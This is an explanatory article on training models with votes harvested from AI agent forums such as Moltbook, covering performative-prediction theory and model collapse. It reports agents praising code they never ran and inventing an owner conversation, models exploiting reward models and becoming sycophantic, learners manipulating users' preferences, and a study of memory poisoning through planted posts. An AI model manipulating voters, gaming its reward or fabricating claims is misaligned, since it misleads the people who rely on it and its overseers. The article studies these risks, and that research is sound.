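# Reward signals harvested from agent communities and the risk of closed feedback loops

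## The proposal and how the loop would work

An agent site is an online community where AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for a person, write most of the posts and comments and cast most of the votes. The best known is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in late January 2026. Like any forum, it accumulates a record of what its members responded to. Developers have trained language models on such records from human forums for years, because a vote or a reply is a judgement of quality that costs almost nothing to collect. When a developer uses a community's reactions or results as a training target, the record becomes a harvested signal.

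Within days of Moltbook's launch, Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic and writes the newsletter Import AI, raised the prospect of using the site to train AI systems. In *Into the mist* (February 2026), he asked what happens when someone filters Moltbook for posts that yield either "rich discussion" or "provable real world problem solving" and turns the whole thing into an environment for training future systems. He also asked what happens when the models trained there arrive on Moltbook and interact with it. He listed these questions alongside others about agent currencies and paid bounties, and did not answer them.

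The proposal differs from ordinary data collection because the developer may harvest the same forum repeatedly. If a model trained on the first harvest posts and votes on the forum before the next one, its output helps shape the data and rewards that train its successors. This cycle is a closed loop when little information enters from outside.

### Moltbook and its owner

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, reply in threads and vote on what they read. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that each submolt has an owner and moderators who can pin or feature posts, and that agents can sort their feeds by Hot, New or Top. Agents also have a karma score. The term comes from Reddit, where karma is roughly the upvotes minus the downvotes on a user's contributions. Votes on such a site record approval and also affect, through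 the ranked feeds, which posts later visitors see.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the owner's computer, where it can manage files and use messaging apps, and it uses whichever language model the owner has chosen. Text files hold the agent's persona, notes about its owner, its long-term knowledge and a list of recurring tasks. Agents visit Moltbook through a mechanism called the heartbeat. At regular intervals, a scheduler wakes the agent without any message from the owner, and the agent reads its task list, does the tasks and goes idle again. Matt Schlicht, Moltbook's founder, says agents visit the site about every half hour. If nothing on a visit seems to need the owner's attention, the software by default shows the owner nothing.

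Each agent is supposed to have a human owner, who tells it to join and usually gives it a few simple personality traits. In *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, Huamani (2026) reported more than 1.6 million registered agents in the first week of February but only about 17,000 owners, a figure that researchers at the security firm Wiz took from the site's database. Gal Nagli, of Wiz, said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. He also said nobody could verify whether a given post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one. Moltbook has since added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can pass it by giving it to a model.

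In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia (2026) counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and found that upvotes grew more slowly than the discussions they belonged to. A developer who used these votes as a reward signal could not assume that each came from a separate judge, or that every judge was an AI agent.

Meta announced on March 10, 2026 that it was buying the site, which it now owns. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), the Moltbook team was to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division intended to speed up the company's model development. Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026) gave March 16 as the expected starting date for Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr. The archive therefore belongs to a company that trains large models, and the site's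 founders went to the division that works on them.

That would make harvesting easy, but it is no evidence that Meta does it. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) quotes the company on "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses" but does not mention training. Moltbook revised its terms of service a few days after the sale, but the main change Digital Today reports is that owners now bear full responsibility for what their agents do. ConductAtlas, a third-party tracker of company policies, lists a provision in Meta's general privacy policy under which Meta trains AI models on users' posts and comments. It is unclear whether that provision covers Moltbook, or whether any Moltbook data has been used to train a Meta model.

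### The four links

For the loop to run, four things have to happen in turn, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

1. The site produces a signal. The agents' votes, replies or solved tasks have to carry some information about the posts, over and above spam, copying and chance.
2. Someone harvests the signal. That means deciding which reactions count, which accounts to trust and what to do about posts that people planted.
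3. Training changes the model. The model moves toward whatever the signal rewards, possibly picking up traits on the way that nobody selected for.
4. The model returns. It posts and votes on the site, and its behaviour there alters the next harvest.

A newly trained model can reach the site without anyone planning it. OpenClaw owners choose the model behind their agent, and one of the popular posts Clark listed was about how it feels to have the underlying model switched from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5. When an owner switches to the newest release, the newly trained model starts posting on the site. The effect depends on how many owners switch. A model that writes one post in a thousand will barely affect the next harvest, unless its posts rise to the top of the feed.

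### Turning a signal into training

A developer can use the harvested reward signals in three main ways, which differ in how closely they tie the model to the community.

The simplest method is to filter posts by their votes and fine-tune on those that remain. If $s(x)$ is the vote score of a post $x$, the developer picks a threshold $\tau$, keeps the posts with $s(x) \geq \tau$, and continues training an existing model to predict the kept text piece by piece. Votes only determine which posts are kept, so a post that barely passed counts the same as the most popular one on the site. The model never sees the rejected posts, so it learns to imitate the kept ones without learning what distinguishes them from the rest.

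A reward model keeps more of the information. Here the developer trains a second model, $r$, to predict which output people or agents will prefer. The model in training then writes new answers, $r$ scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

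where $\pi$ is the model in training, $x$ a prompt and $y$ its answer. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Because the model writes its own answers, it can go beyond anything the community ever posted. It can also wander into places where $r$ is wrong, and training will then push it toward the error.

Clark's wording suggests reinforcement learning on the site itself, which would couple training to the community most tightly. The agent posts, waits, and takes the votes and replies it gets as its reward. He called this a "long-horizon" environment, meaning that the reward comes only after many steps, since a useful thread may take days to develop. A developer could train the agent on the live site or, much faster, on a replica filled with other agents. On the live site, the agent's output feeds back into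 the community during training, because every practice attempt is also a post that other agents read, vote on and perhaps remember.

All three methods reinforce whatever the signal measures, and Clark's two filters measure different things. "Rich discussion" measures engagement, such as votes, replies or attention. "Provable" problem solving is a stricter standard, but how strict depends on whether the check is external or internal. An external check does not depend on any model's opinion; examples are running a program and verifying a formal proof. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ground-truth answers, unit tests (small programs that test other programs) and formal checkers as the sources of reward behind large recent gains in mathematics and coding. An internal check is done by the model itself or by similar models, such as a majority vote among several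 attempts or a thread of agents agreeing that a fix works.

On a forum, it is easy to confuse a solved problem with a claim to have solved one. In Moltbook's first days, its most upvoted post was an account of a routine coding job. Agents in the comments called it brilliant, which they could do without running any code. Another agent described a conversation with its owner that the owner said had never happened. A filter for solved problems that relied on such reports would select popular accounts of solutions, whether or not the solutions worked. A developer would need posts that contain the code or proof itself, and would have to test it outside the forum. No external check exists for much of what agents discuss, including how they should relate to Claude (one of the posts Clark saw treated it like a god).

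### A faster loop through memory

Agents on these sites already influence one another without any training. Clark described Moltbook as a "shared, read/write scratchpad" and asked how agents might use it to influence newcomers that arrive with no history. This influence can work through OpenClaw's heartbeat visits, which run in the same session as the owner's ordinary conversation, so posts the agent reads in the background share a working context with the owner's requests. Some of that context may later go into the agent's long-term memory file, either because the owner asks for it or because the software saves notes before compressing an overlong session. The agent loads this file at the start of later sessions.

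Zhang and colleagues tested this path on an isolated replica of Moltbook, using false but ordinary-looking posts about software security, financial decisions and academic references. The posts misled agents' later answers in the same session in up to 61 percent of cases. Routine saving carried the false content into long-term memory at rates of up to 91 percent, and it affected behaviour in new sessions at rates of up to 76 percent. These maximums come from a range of conditions, all tested on one version of OpenClaw from January 2026. The effect persisted when the researchers mixed the false posts among harmless ones. In the short term, the appearance that other agents agreed influenced agents most.

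This loop can complete a cycle in hours without changing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It affects only the agents that visited the site, and an owner can undo the effects by editing a file. Training a model on data from the site would be slower but would affect everyone who uses that model, including people who have never heard of Moltbook.

The two loops still interact. If apparent agreement sways what agents say, it probably also sways how they vote, so a thousand upvotes may reflect a few independent judgements and many agents following them. Memory also makes changes in behaviour harder to explain, because when agents across a site drift toward the same habit, an observer can't tell from the posts alone whether their models changed or they had all been reading the same threads.

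### Precedents with human communities

Harvesting forums for training data is an old practice. OpenAI built WebText, the training text for its 2019 model GPT-2, by collecting pages that Reddit users had linked to and keeping those whose links had earned at least three karma, about eight million documents in all. The votes served as a rough quality filter, mostly for pages from elsewhere on the web. The later Stanford Human Preferences dataset used votes to compare answers. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments, each pair replying to the same Reddit post. The higher-scoring comment counts as preferred only if it was not posted first, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. Votes on Moltbook would need the same care, because a post's position in the feed also affects who reads it.

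Two projects from 2026 went on to reinforcement learning. In May, *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) fitted a reward model to Reddit votes. Scott and Roberts took about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40 percent of its parent comment's. A small Llama model trained to predict that label from the text of the conversation was right about 71 percent of the time on unseen comments. Its predictions then served as the reward for six language models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, each trained once on ordinary chat data and once on Reddit conversations. The experiments used 20 GPU-hours, so cost would not prevent anyone from trying the same with an agent site's votes at this scale.

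The gains were modest. All six models improved at recognising humour, but their scores stayed near 0.5, the level expected from guessing on a two-choice test if the score is plain accuracy. After training on chat data, five of the six became less toxic and less likely to agree with whatever the user believed.

After training on chat data, however, all six models scored worse on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness built around common misconceptions. Their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, hardly changed, so forgetting is an unlikely cause. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward signal itself conflicts with accuracy, and they report a loss of truthfulness in every condition. But in their own table, the three Pythia models scored higher on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit conversations, with one rising from −23.2 to −5.4. The results support a narrower claim, that a reward learned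 from votes lowered truthfulness in models that had never trained on the forum's text.

*KARMA* has two other results that matter more for agent sites than its main ones. When Scott and Roberts gave the reward model the community's name and the time of posting, it predicted karma better, but the models trained on it tended to be worse. Falcon-1B, for example, had a toxicity score of 0.058 before training, 0.041 after training with the plainer reward model, and 0.100 after training with the one that had the extra information. A developer therefore cannot choose a reward model by how well it predicts votes.

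The 8-billion-parameter Llama model became slightly more sycophantic under training that made the other models less so. Scott and Roberts suspect, but did not test, that it could exploit the reward model more easily because both belong to the Llama family. If they are right, an agent site is a problematic source of reward, since the agents casting votes will often come from the same family as the model in training.

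Tong and colleagues used a slower signal, citations of scientific papers, and in March 2026 named their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. From 2.1 million papers they made about 720,000 pairs, each from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. They rewarded a model called Scientific Judge whenever it picked the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 69.7 to 82.7 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6. The model reached 83.1 percent on papers published after the training period, and its judgement also generalized to peer-review scores. This is good evidence, checked against real citation counts, that a model can learn something from a community's record that holds beyond it.

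The second stage has weaker support. Scientific Thinker reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. In training it wrote a group of ideas for each paper, and a 4-billion-parameter judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won, or $w/(G-1)$ for an idea that beat $w$ of the others in a group of $G$. After training, the 30-billion-parameter Thinker beat its untrained version on 81.5 percent of test papers. Three other language models picked the winners by majority vote, and nobody carried out any of the ideas, so this is an internal check. When Tong and colleagues swapped in a reward model that had not had the citation training, the Thinker still won 73.0 percent. Most of the measured improvement thus came from training toward a language model's taste, even without the citation training, and the scientific community's feedback added 8.5 percentage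 points.

Both projects cover the first three links, with people supplying the signal, but stop before the fourth, the return. The Reddit-trained models did not then post on Reddit, and the Thinker's ideas did not enter the literature to gather citations. Companies that retrain chatbots on users' reactions come closer to completing the loop, but those reactions also come from people. It is not established whether any developer or researcher has run all four links on an agent site.

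## Theory: what retraining on data the model has influenced converges to

No run of the whole loop has been documented, so the best guide to where it would end up is a branch of learning theory about models that change their own future training data. The theory began with forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave such cases a general mathematical form. It uses the term performativity for the effect of a deployed model on the data later used to train or evaluate it.

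The simplest case on an agent site is a reward model that predicts votes. Its scores may also influence those votes by determining which posts a feed promotes or what kind of posts newly trained agents write.

### Stable points and optimal points

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss, or error, on a piece of data $z$. The central object is the distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the data that appear once the developer has deployed model $\theta$. In what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimization, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fits the best model to them and deploys that one:

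$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, because no other model has a lower loss on the data that its deployment produces. An optimal point is a model with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce. The two criteria can reward quite different behaviour.

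Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The coin lands heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \mu + \varepsilon\theta$, and the model forecasts $\tfrac12 + \theta$. The stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the stable model forecasts a 64.3 percent chance of heads, which matches the actual probability. The optimal model forecasts 75 percent, but the actual probability is 67.5 percent. Its average squared error is still lower (0.225 against 0.230), because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. A developer who minimizes loss measured after deployment can end up rewarding a model for influencing the outcome.

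Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three quantities. The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness $L$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum, and so how firmly the data pin down one best model. If $G$ is one round of retraining, Perdomo and colleagues proved that

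$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta') \rVert \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

When $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two models by at least a constant factor, so every starting model approaches the same stable point at least that fast. If there is also a limit on how fast the loss can change with the data, the stable point is within a constant times $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the optimal one. When the model's influence is weak, retraining therefore settles quickly and there is little to gain from manipulation.

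Without these conditions, retraining can fail to converge even in simple examples. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. This setup has no stable point. If a model predicts 1, the outcomes are 0, so the retrained model predicts 0, the outcomes become 1, and the predictions alternate forever.

Real systems have such jumps wherever people act on a cutoff. Public schools in Wisconsin, for instance, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and actual graduation rates jump at that threshold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) calls the assumption that influence is weak and smooth "patently false in practice". A ranked feed probably has the same problem, since a small change in score can move a post from a page that agents read to one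 they don't.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ exceeds 1, even slightly, finding a stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that computer scientists do not expect any algorithm to solve efficiently. This holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model.

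A developer who accepts a weaker kind of stability can avoid this problem. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that if a training method has "no regret", meaning that its average loss over time is hardly worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, then a random draw from the models it produces is stable on average, however the population responds. In the alternating example, fitting each new model to all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, is enough. The predictions then hover just above and just below one half, the outcomes split between 0 and 1, and no fixed prediction would have done noticeably better. But individual models may keep changing, and the guarantee does not cover whether the votes were worth predicting.

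### A result for strong feedback

A loop on an agent site could easily fall outside the weak-influence regime. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, allows the influence to be as strong as one likes, and in return assumes more about its form. After the developer deploys a predictor $h$, the average outcome for an item $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] = \alpha f^*(x) + \beta h(x)$$

Here $f^*$ is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model, and $\alpha > 0$ is its strength. The coefficient $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback (unrelated to the penalty weight $\beta$ in the reinforcement learning objective). Hardt's example is the watch time of a video, which depends partly on the video's quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it. That prominence depends in turn on the predicted watch time.

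The developer fits a new predictor by squared error, with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions. For each item, this means choosing the number $a$ that minimizes $\mathbb{E}[(a-Y)^2] + \delta a^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = \mathbb{E}[Y]/(1+\delta)$, and so the update is

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

A predictor that the update leaves unchanged must satisfy $(1+\delta)f = \alpha f^* + \beta f$, which gives the fixed point

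$$f_\delta = \frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\, f^*$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that every round multiplies the distance from this fixed point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$. Retraining therefore converges whenever $|\beta| < 1+\delta$.

With no penalty, retraining converges only if $\beta$ is below 1. At exactly 1, each round adds another $\alpha f^*$ to the scores, so they grow without limit. Above 1, the first model's errors grow along with the signal. A penalty larger than $\beta - 1$ restores convergence. Developers normally use such penalties to keep a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty damps the feedback. It also shrinks every score, so the final scores no longer match the actual votes, but the items stay in the order $f^*$ gives them.

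When only the order matters, as in a feed, normalization does the same job without a penalty. After every round the developer rescales the predictor to length 1 and deploys the result, $z_t$. What remains is its direction, that is, the relative scores of the items. Let $\varphi_t$ be the angle between $z_t$ and the stable signal. Hardt proved that

$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2} \;\le\; \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{t} \tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2}$$

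for any positive feedback, unless the first model is the exact opposite of the signal. The factor is below 1 as long as $\alpha$ is above zero. Even a very weak signal wins in the end, because it pushes in the same direction every round while the feedback only repeats what was there before.

### When votes are 10 percent quality

Suppose votes on an agent site depend 10 percent on quality and 90 percent on the model's own ranking, so $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$. Hardt uses the same proportions for clicks. Without a penalty, the fixed point is $\frac{0.1}{1-0.9} f^* = f^*$, which is quality.

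Suppose a good post has a quality of 8 but the first model scores it at 2. Its votes are then $0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.6$. The second model learns to predict 2.6, and the next votes are 3.14. A bad post with a quality of 2 and a first score of 8 falls to 7.4 and then to 6.86. The good post overtakes the bad one after seven rounds. Each round multiplies the error by 0.9, so it falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds, when the two posts score about 7.4 and 2.6.

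The normalized version has the same factor, $0.9/(0.1+0.9)$. A ranking that starts out unrelated to quality (at 90 degrees to it) is within about 11 degrees of it after 22 rounds.

This result is encouraging, given that the votes in any one round mostly reflect the previous model. But 22 rounds is a long time for a company that releases a model every few months. If quality made up 1 percent of the votes, reaching the same accuracy would take 230 rounds. The calculation also uses average votes, as if every post had unlimited voters. If each new model fits noisy votes exactly, some of every round's noise carries over into later rounds, and the typical error never falls below about 2.3 times the noise of a single round. When quality makes up 1 percent of the votes, that minimum is about 7 times the noise of a single round.

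The ranking is also less reliable when feedback is stronger for some posts than for others. Hardt lets $\beta$ depend on the item, which gives a stable point of $s(x)/(1-\beta(x))$, where $s(x)$ is the stable part of the votes. For example, a post on a fashionable topic might have $s = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and one on an obscure topic $s = 1.0$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Retraining takes the fashionable post to 4 and the obscure one to 2, even though the obscure post's stable part is two and a half times as large. A penalty of $\delta = 1$ would restore the order, with the fashionable post at about 0.36 and the obscure one at about 0.67.

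This argument for a strong penalty depends on the simple linear response. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization, the general term for such penalties, can be "destructive" and remove the equilibria a developer would want to reach.

### A missing signal, or the wrong one

If $\alpha$ is zero, the votes contain only the model's own influence. Without normalization and with $\beta = 0.9$, all scores shrink by 10 percent each round and their order never changes. With normalization, $z_{t+1} = z_t$, so the model keeps the direction it started with. The site will always appear to favour whatever the first model happened to favour.

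A developer would have trouble telling successful convergence from convergence to a point that depends on the starting model. In both cases, the rankings would be steady and the model would predict the votes well. Comparing runs from different starting models would reveal the difference, but a developer who has run the loop once has only one starting model to go by. Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback strength from successive updates. The case for optimism therefore depends on whether agent votes contain any stable signal.

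Even a stable signal may not measure quality, because $f^*$ is defined only as the part of the votes that stays the same when the deployed model changes. Suppose most voting agents run on a few related language models that all favor long, confident posts. That preference would be present whichever reward model the developer deployed, so it would count as stable signal. If the voters respond to quality $q$ and to a shared preference $b$, then $f^* = q + b$, and retraining converges to the sum. More rounds or more voters of the same kind would not separate the two.

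Retraining could even make a good model worse. If a developer started with a reward model based on careful human judgements, with a direction close to $q$, retraining would move it toward $q + b$. Its accuracy at predicting votes, the usual measure of quality, would rise as this happened.

The quirk may also change over time. When owners switch their agents to the newly trained model, that model's preferences directly affect the votes. The quirk then becomes part of the feedback instead of a fixed property of the voters, so $\beta$ rises and $\alpha$ may fall.

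### Training that can gain by changing the voters

Each round of repeated risk minimization takes the latest votes as given and fits the model to them. The deployed model may well change the voters, but training does not reward it for doing so, which is a reassuring limitation. Reinforcement learning over a long horizon, which Clark proposed for Moltbook, can reward the model for changing the voters. If the reward is the total of votes over several weeks, a post that makes other agents easier to please next week increases the reward. In Hardt's terms, a long-horizon agent can increase its reward by changing $f^*$, which retraining takes as given.

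*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learners come to exploit auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs that the system's own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive users away is present whenever doing so would raise the recommender's score. It is hidden if the recommender behaves as though the incentive did not exist, usually because the training method considers only immediate results.

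Krueger and colleagues first used a deliberately simple prediction task. The learner had to guess two random numbers, each centred on zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for the second number made the first one less variable at the next step, which increased the current error but lowered later ones. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The measure of success stayed the same, but with large populations the learners often accepted larger current errors to make later predictions easier.

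The second experiment was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent played against its own past choices. Defecting gained half a point immediately but lost a full point at the next step. An agent trained only on immediate reward should defect, and without population-based training it did. With population-based training, agents often cooperated with their future selves, a long-range strategy the designers had meant to rule out. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in 10 of 30 runs without any selection among learners, but only from a starting condition that Krueger and colleagues had set up by hand.

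They also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience. When compared at equal accuracy, the recommenders with population-based training changed interests more than the others above 60 percent accuracy and less below it, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the incentive. They designed the simulated users to be changeable, so the results are evidence about learners and not about real audiences.

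The selection step is the worrying part for an agent site. A company that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that earns the most votes over a month has added an outer loop of this kind, even if each version only fitted past data. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the two simple tests but made no significant difference on the simulated news site.

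*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) measures, again in simulation, how much a recommender gains by changing its users' preferences. A recommender trained without a penalty for shifting preferences scored 7.49 when judged by its users' final preferences, but −0.08 when judged by their initial ones. One trained with a penalty scored 5.28 by final preferences and 6.21 by initial ones. A developer who saw only the final votes would have chosen the recommender trained without the penalty.

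Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. If the developer holds the environment's last response fixed while training, the procedure is again a form of retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) proved that a regularized version converges to a stable policy under certain conditions on the environment. That policy can still earn a poor reward. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) included a small simulation in which the reward for an action was the probability that the current policy gave it. Retraining started from a policy that made all four actions equally likely and stayed there, because that policy was already stable. An algorithm that took the environment's response into account did better. With such a reward, an agent can gain by committing to almost any habit, because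 an action earns more the more often the agent takes it.

Foresight can also improve alignment, however. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analysed training in which a language model's outputs go back into the data for its reward model. A change in the language model affects both its present reward and the future reward model, but standard methods ignore the second effect. The language model then exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces them. When Gauthier and colleagues included the second effect, the language model avoided outputs that the reward model overrated. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this approach gave better-aligned answers than standard training.

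Their analysis refits the reward model to a fixed true utility, so an overrated output will lose its advantage at the next refit, and a far-sighted learner has reason to avoid it. An agent site has no such fixed target, and where the voters themselves can change, the next refit may confirm the overrating. Whether foresight helps or harms therefore depends on whether the reward is tied to something the learner cannot influence.

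### Where language models on a live site break the assumptions

Strong convexity is the first assumption to fail for neural networks. They have many parameter settings that fit the same data about equally well, so the loss has no single sharp minimum. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. Hardt's main results also work with predictions, but they assume that every round of training finds the best possible predictor.

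Hardt also assumes that the deployed model never completely removes any kind of item. The result holds even if the model makes some posts a thousand times rarer, because the best prediction for each post does not depend on how often the post appears. But if agents stop writing a kind of post, or the feed hides it from everyone, there are no votes to correct the model's predictions about it. With finite data, very rare posts have almost the same problem.

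The original framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Agents with memory files violate this assumption, because what they read last month affects how they respond today. Farina and Perdomo's random-mixture result covers populations with a history, as well as several developers training at once, but its guarantee is still an average over many models. Their faster method needs more deployments as the number of parameters grows, and they proved that no method can do much better in the worst case when high accuracy is required. The method is therefore practical for a small scoring model but not for a language model with billions of parameters.

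A live site also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) treats the data as a mixture in which a share $w$ comes from outside the model's influence. The convergence condition then loosens to $(1-w)\,\varepsilon L/\gamma < 1$, so if half the data comes from outside, the other half can be twice as sensitive to the model. If the outside share keeps changing, the stable point also moves, and each retraining targets the stable point from the previous round. The accumulated error can grow with the total distance the stable point moves. On Moltbook, some of what looks like outside data would come from other companies' models, which may have trained on the same archive.

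The largest gap in these results is that they mostly concern models that predict, while a language model also writes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated training on pairwise preferences, where the latest model supplies both the answers that voters compare and the starting point for the next round. If the preferences are circular, with voters favouring jokes over essays, essays over code and code over jokes, the model can switch between them indefinitely. If the preferences form a consistent order, the model can collapse to producing only the favourite. Milder updates and a larger share of comparisons from other sources can prevent both outcomes.

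A case with two answers shows how the collapse happens. Suppose voters prefer answer A to answer B 60 percent of the time. A reward model fitted to those votes would estimate 60 percent in every round. Under the update rule that Chen and colleagues analyse, with a drift penalty weight of 1, a model that starts by giving each answer equally often multiplies its odds of choosing A by about 1.1 every round. After 50 rounds it gives answer A about 148 times as often as B, although voters still prefer B 40 percent of the time.

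## Theory: what happens when preferred outputs become the next training set

Self-consuming training is repeated training on data from earlier versions of a model or from other models. Fine-tuning a model on an agent site's most popular posts is an example if the model's predecessors wrote many of those posts. Training on model outputs loses information even when nobody selects among them, and selection makes some outputs more common at the expense of others.

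### What copying loses

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on model output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) traced it to three kinds of error. A finite training set misses some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent its data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best model available. Each generation of models inherits the earlier errors and adds its own.

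Sampling error alone can eliminate rare kinds of post. Suppose one post in 1,000 takes an unusual view, and the developer trains each new model on 1,000 posts from the previous one. The chance that a sample contains no such post is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a model that reproduces its data perfectly will never write one again, and neither will its successors. Over enough rounds, every kind of post but one disappears, and the chance that a given kind is the one left equals its original share of posts.

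The researchers' test on language models had a milder outcome. They fine-tuned Meta's small OPT-125m model on a standard set of Wikipedia text. Each generation produced the next training set by continuing every passage in the original one. Later models could still do the task, but less well. They increasingly generated text the first model rated as highly likely, along with some text it would never have generated. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about something translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

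### Keeping the old data

Developers seldom throw away a whole training set after one use, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the first. The error on real test data rose with every round when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to them. For variational autoencoders, an older type of image model, the error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly, and the faces they generated lost details such as glasses.

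Gerstgrasser and colleagues used linear regression to explain the difference between replacing and accumulating data. If each round replaces the data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows linearly. If the data accumulate, round $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the pool, and its noise adds about $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays bounded. This bound depends on keeping the earlier data as well as on the pool's growth. If the latest model instead rewrites the whole pool at its new size every round, each round's contribution shrinks only as $1/i$, and the total still grows without limit, although slowly.

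Some of the later dispute is about what "model collapse" means. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image model's error doubled within five rounds and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had risen, and another said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who also worked on the accumulation study, and his co-authors argue that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on deleting all real data after each round. They take the loss of rare content more seriously. Average error can hide that loss. It can also mislead because, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) points out, a company trains one line of models, and variety can vanish with certainty in a single line.

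Researchers have not settled how much outside data a developer needs to mix into each round of a loop. Such data is commonly called reference data. In a pessimistic result for regression, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that if even 1 percent of the data is synthetic, larger training sets can stop improving the model. This limits progress but does not imply that each generation is worse than the last. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) starts from the same limit but also describes how synthetic data can help by reducing bias.

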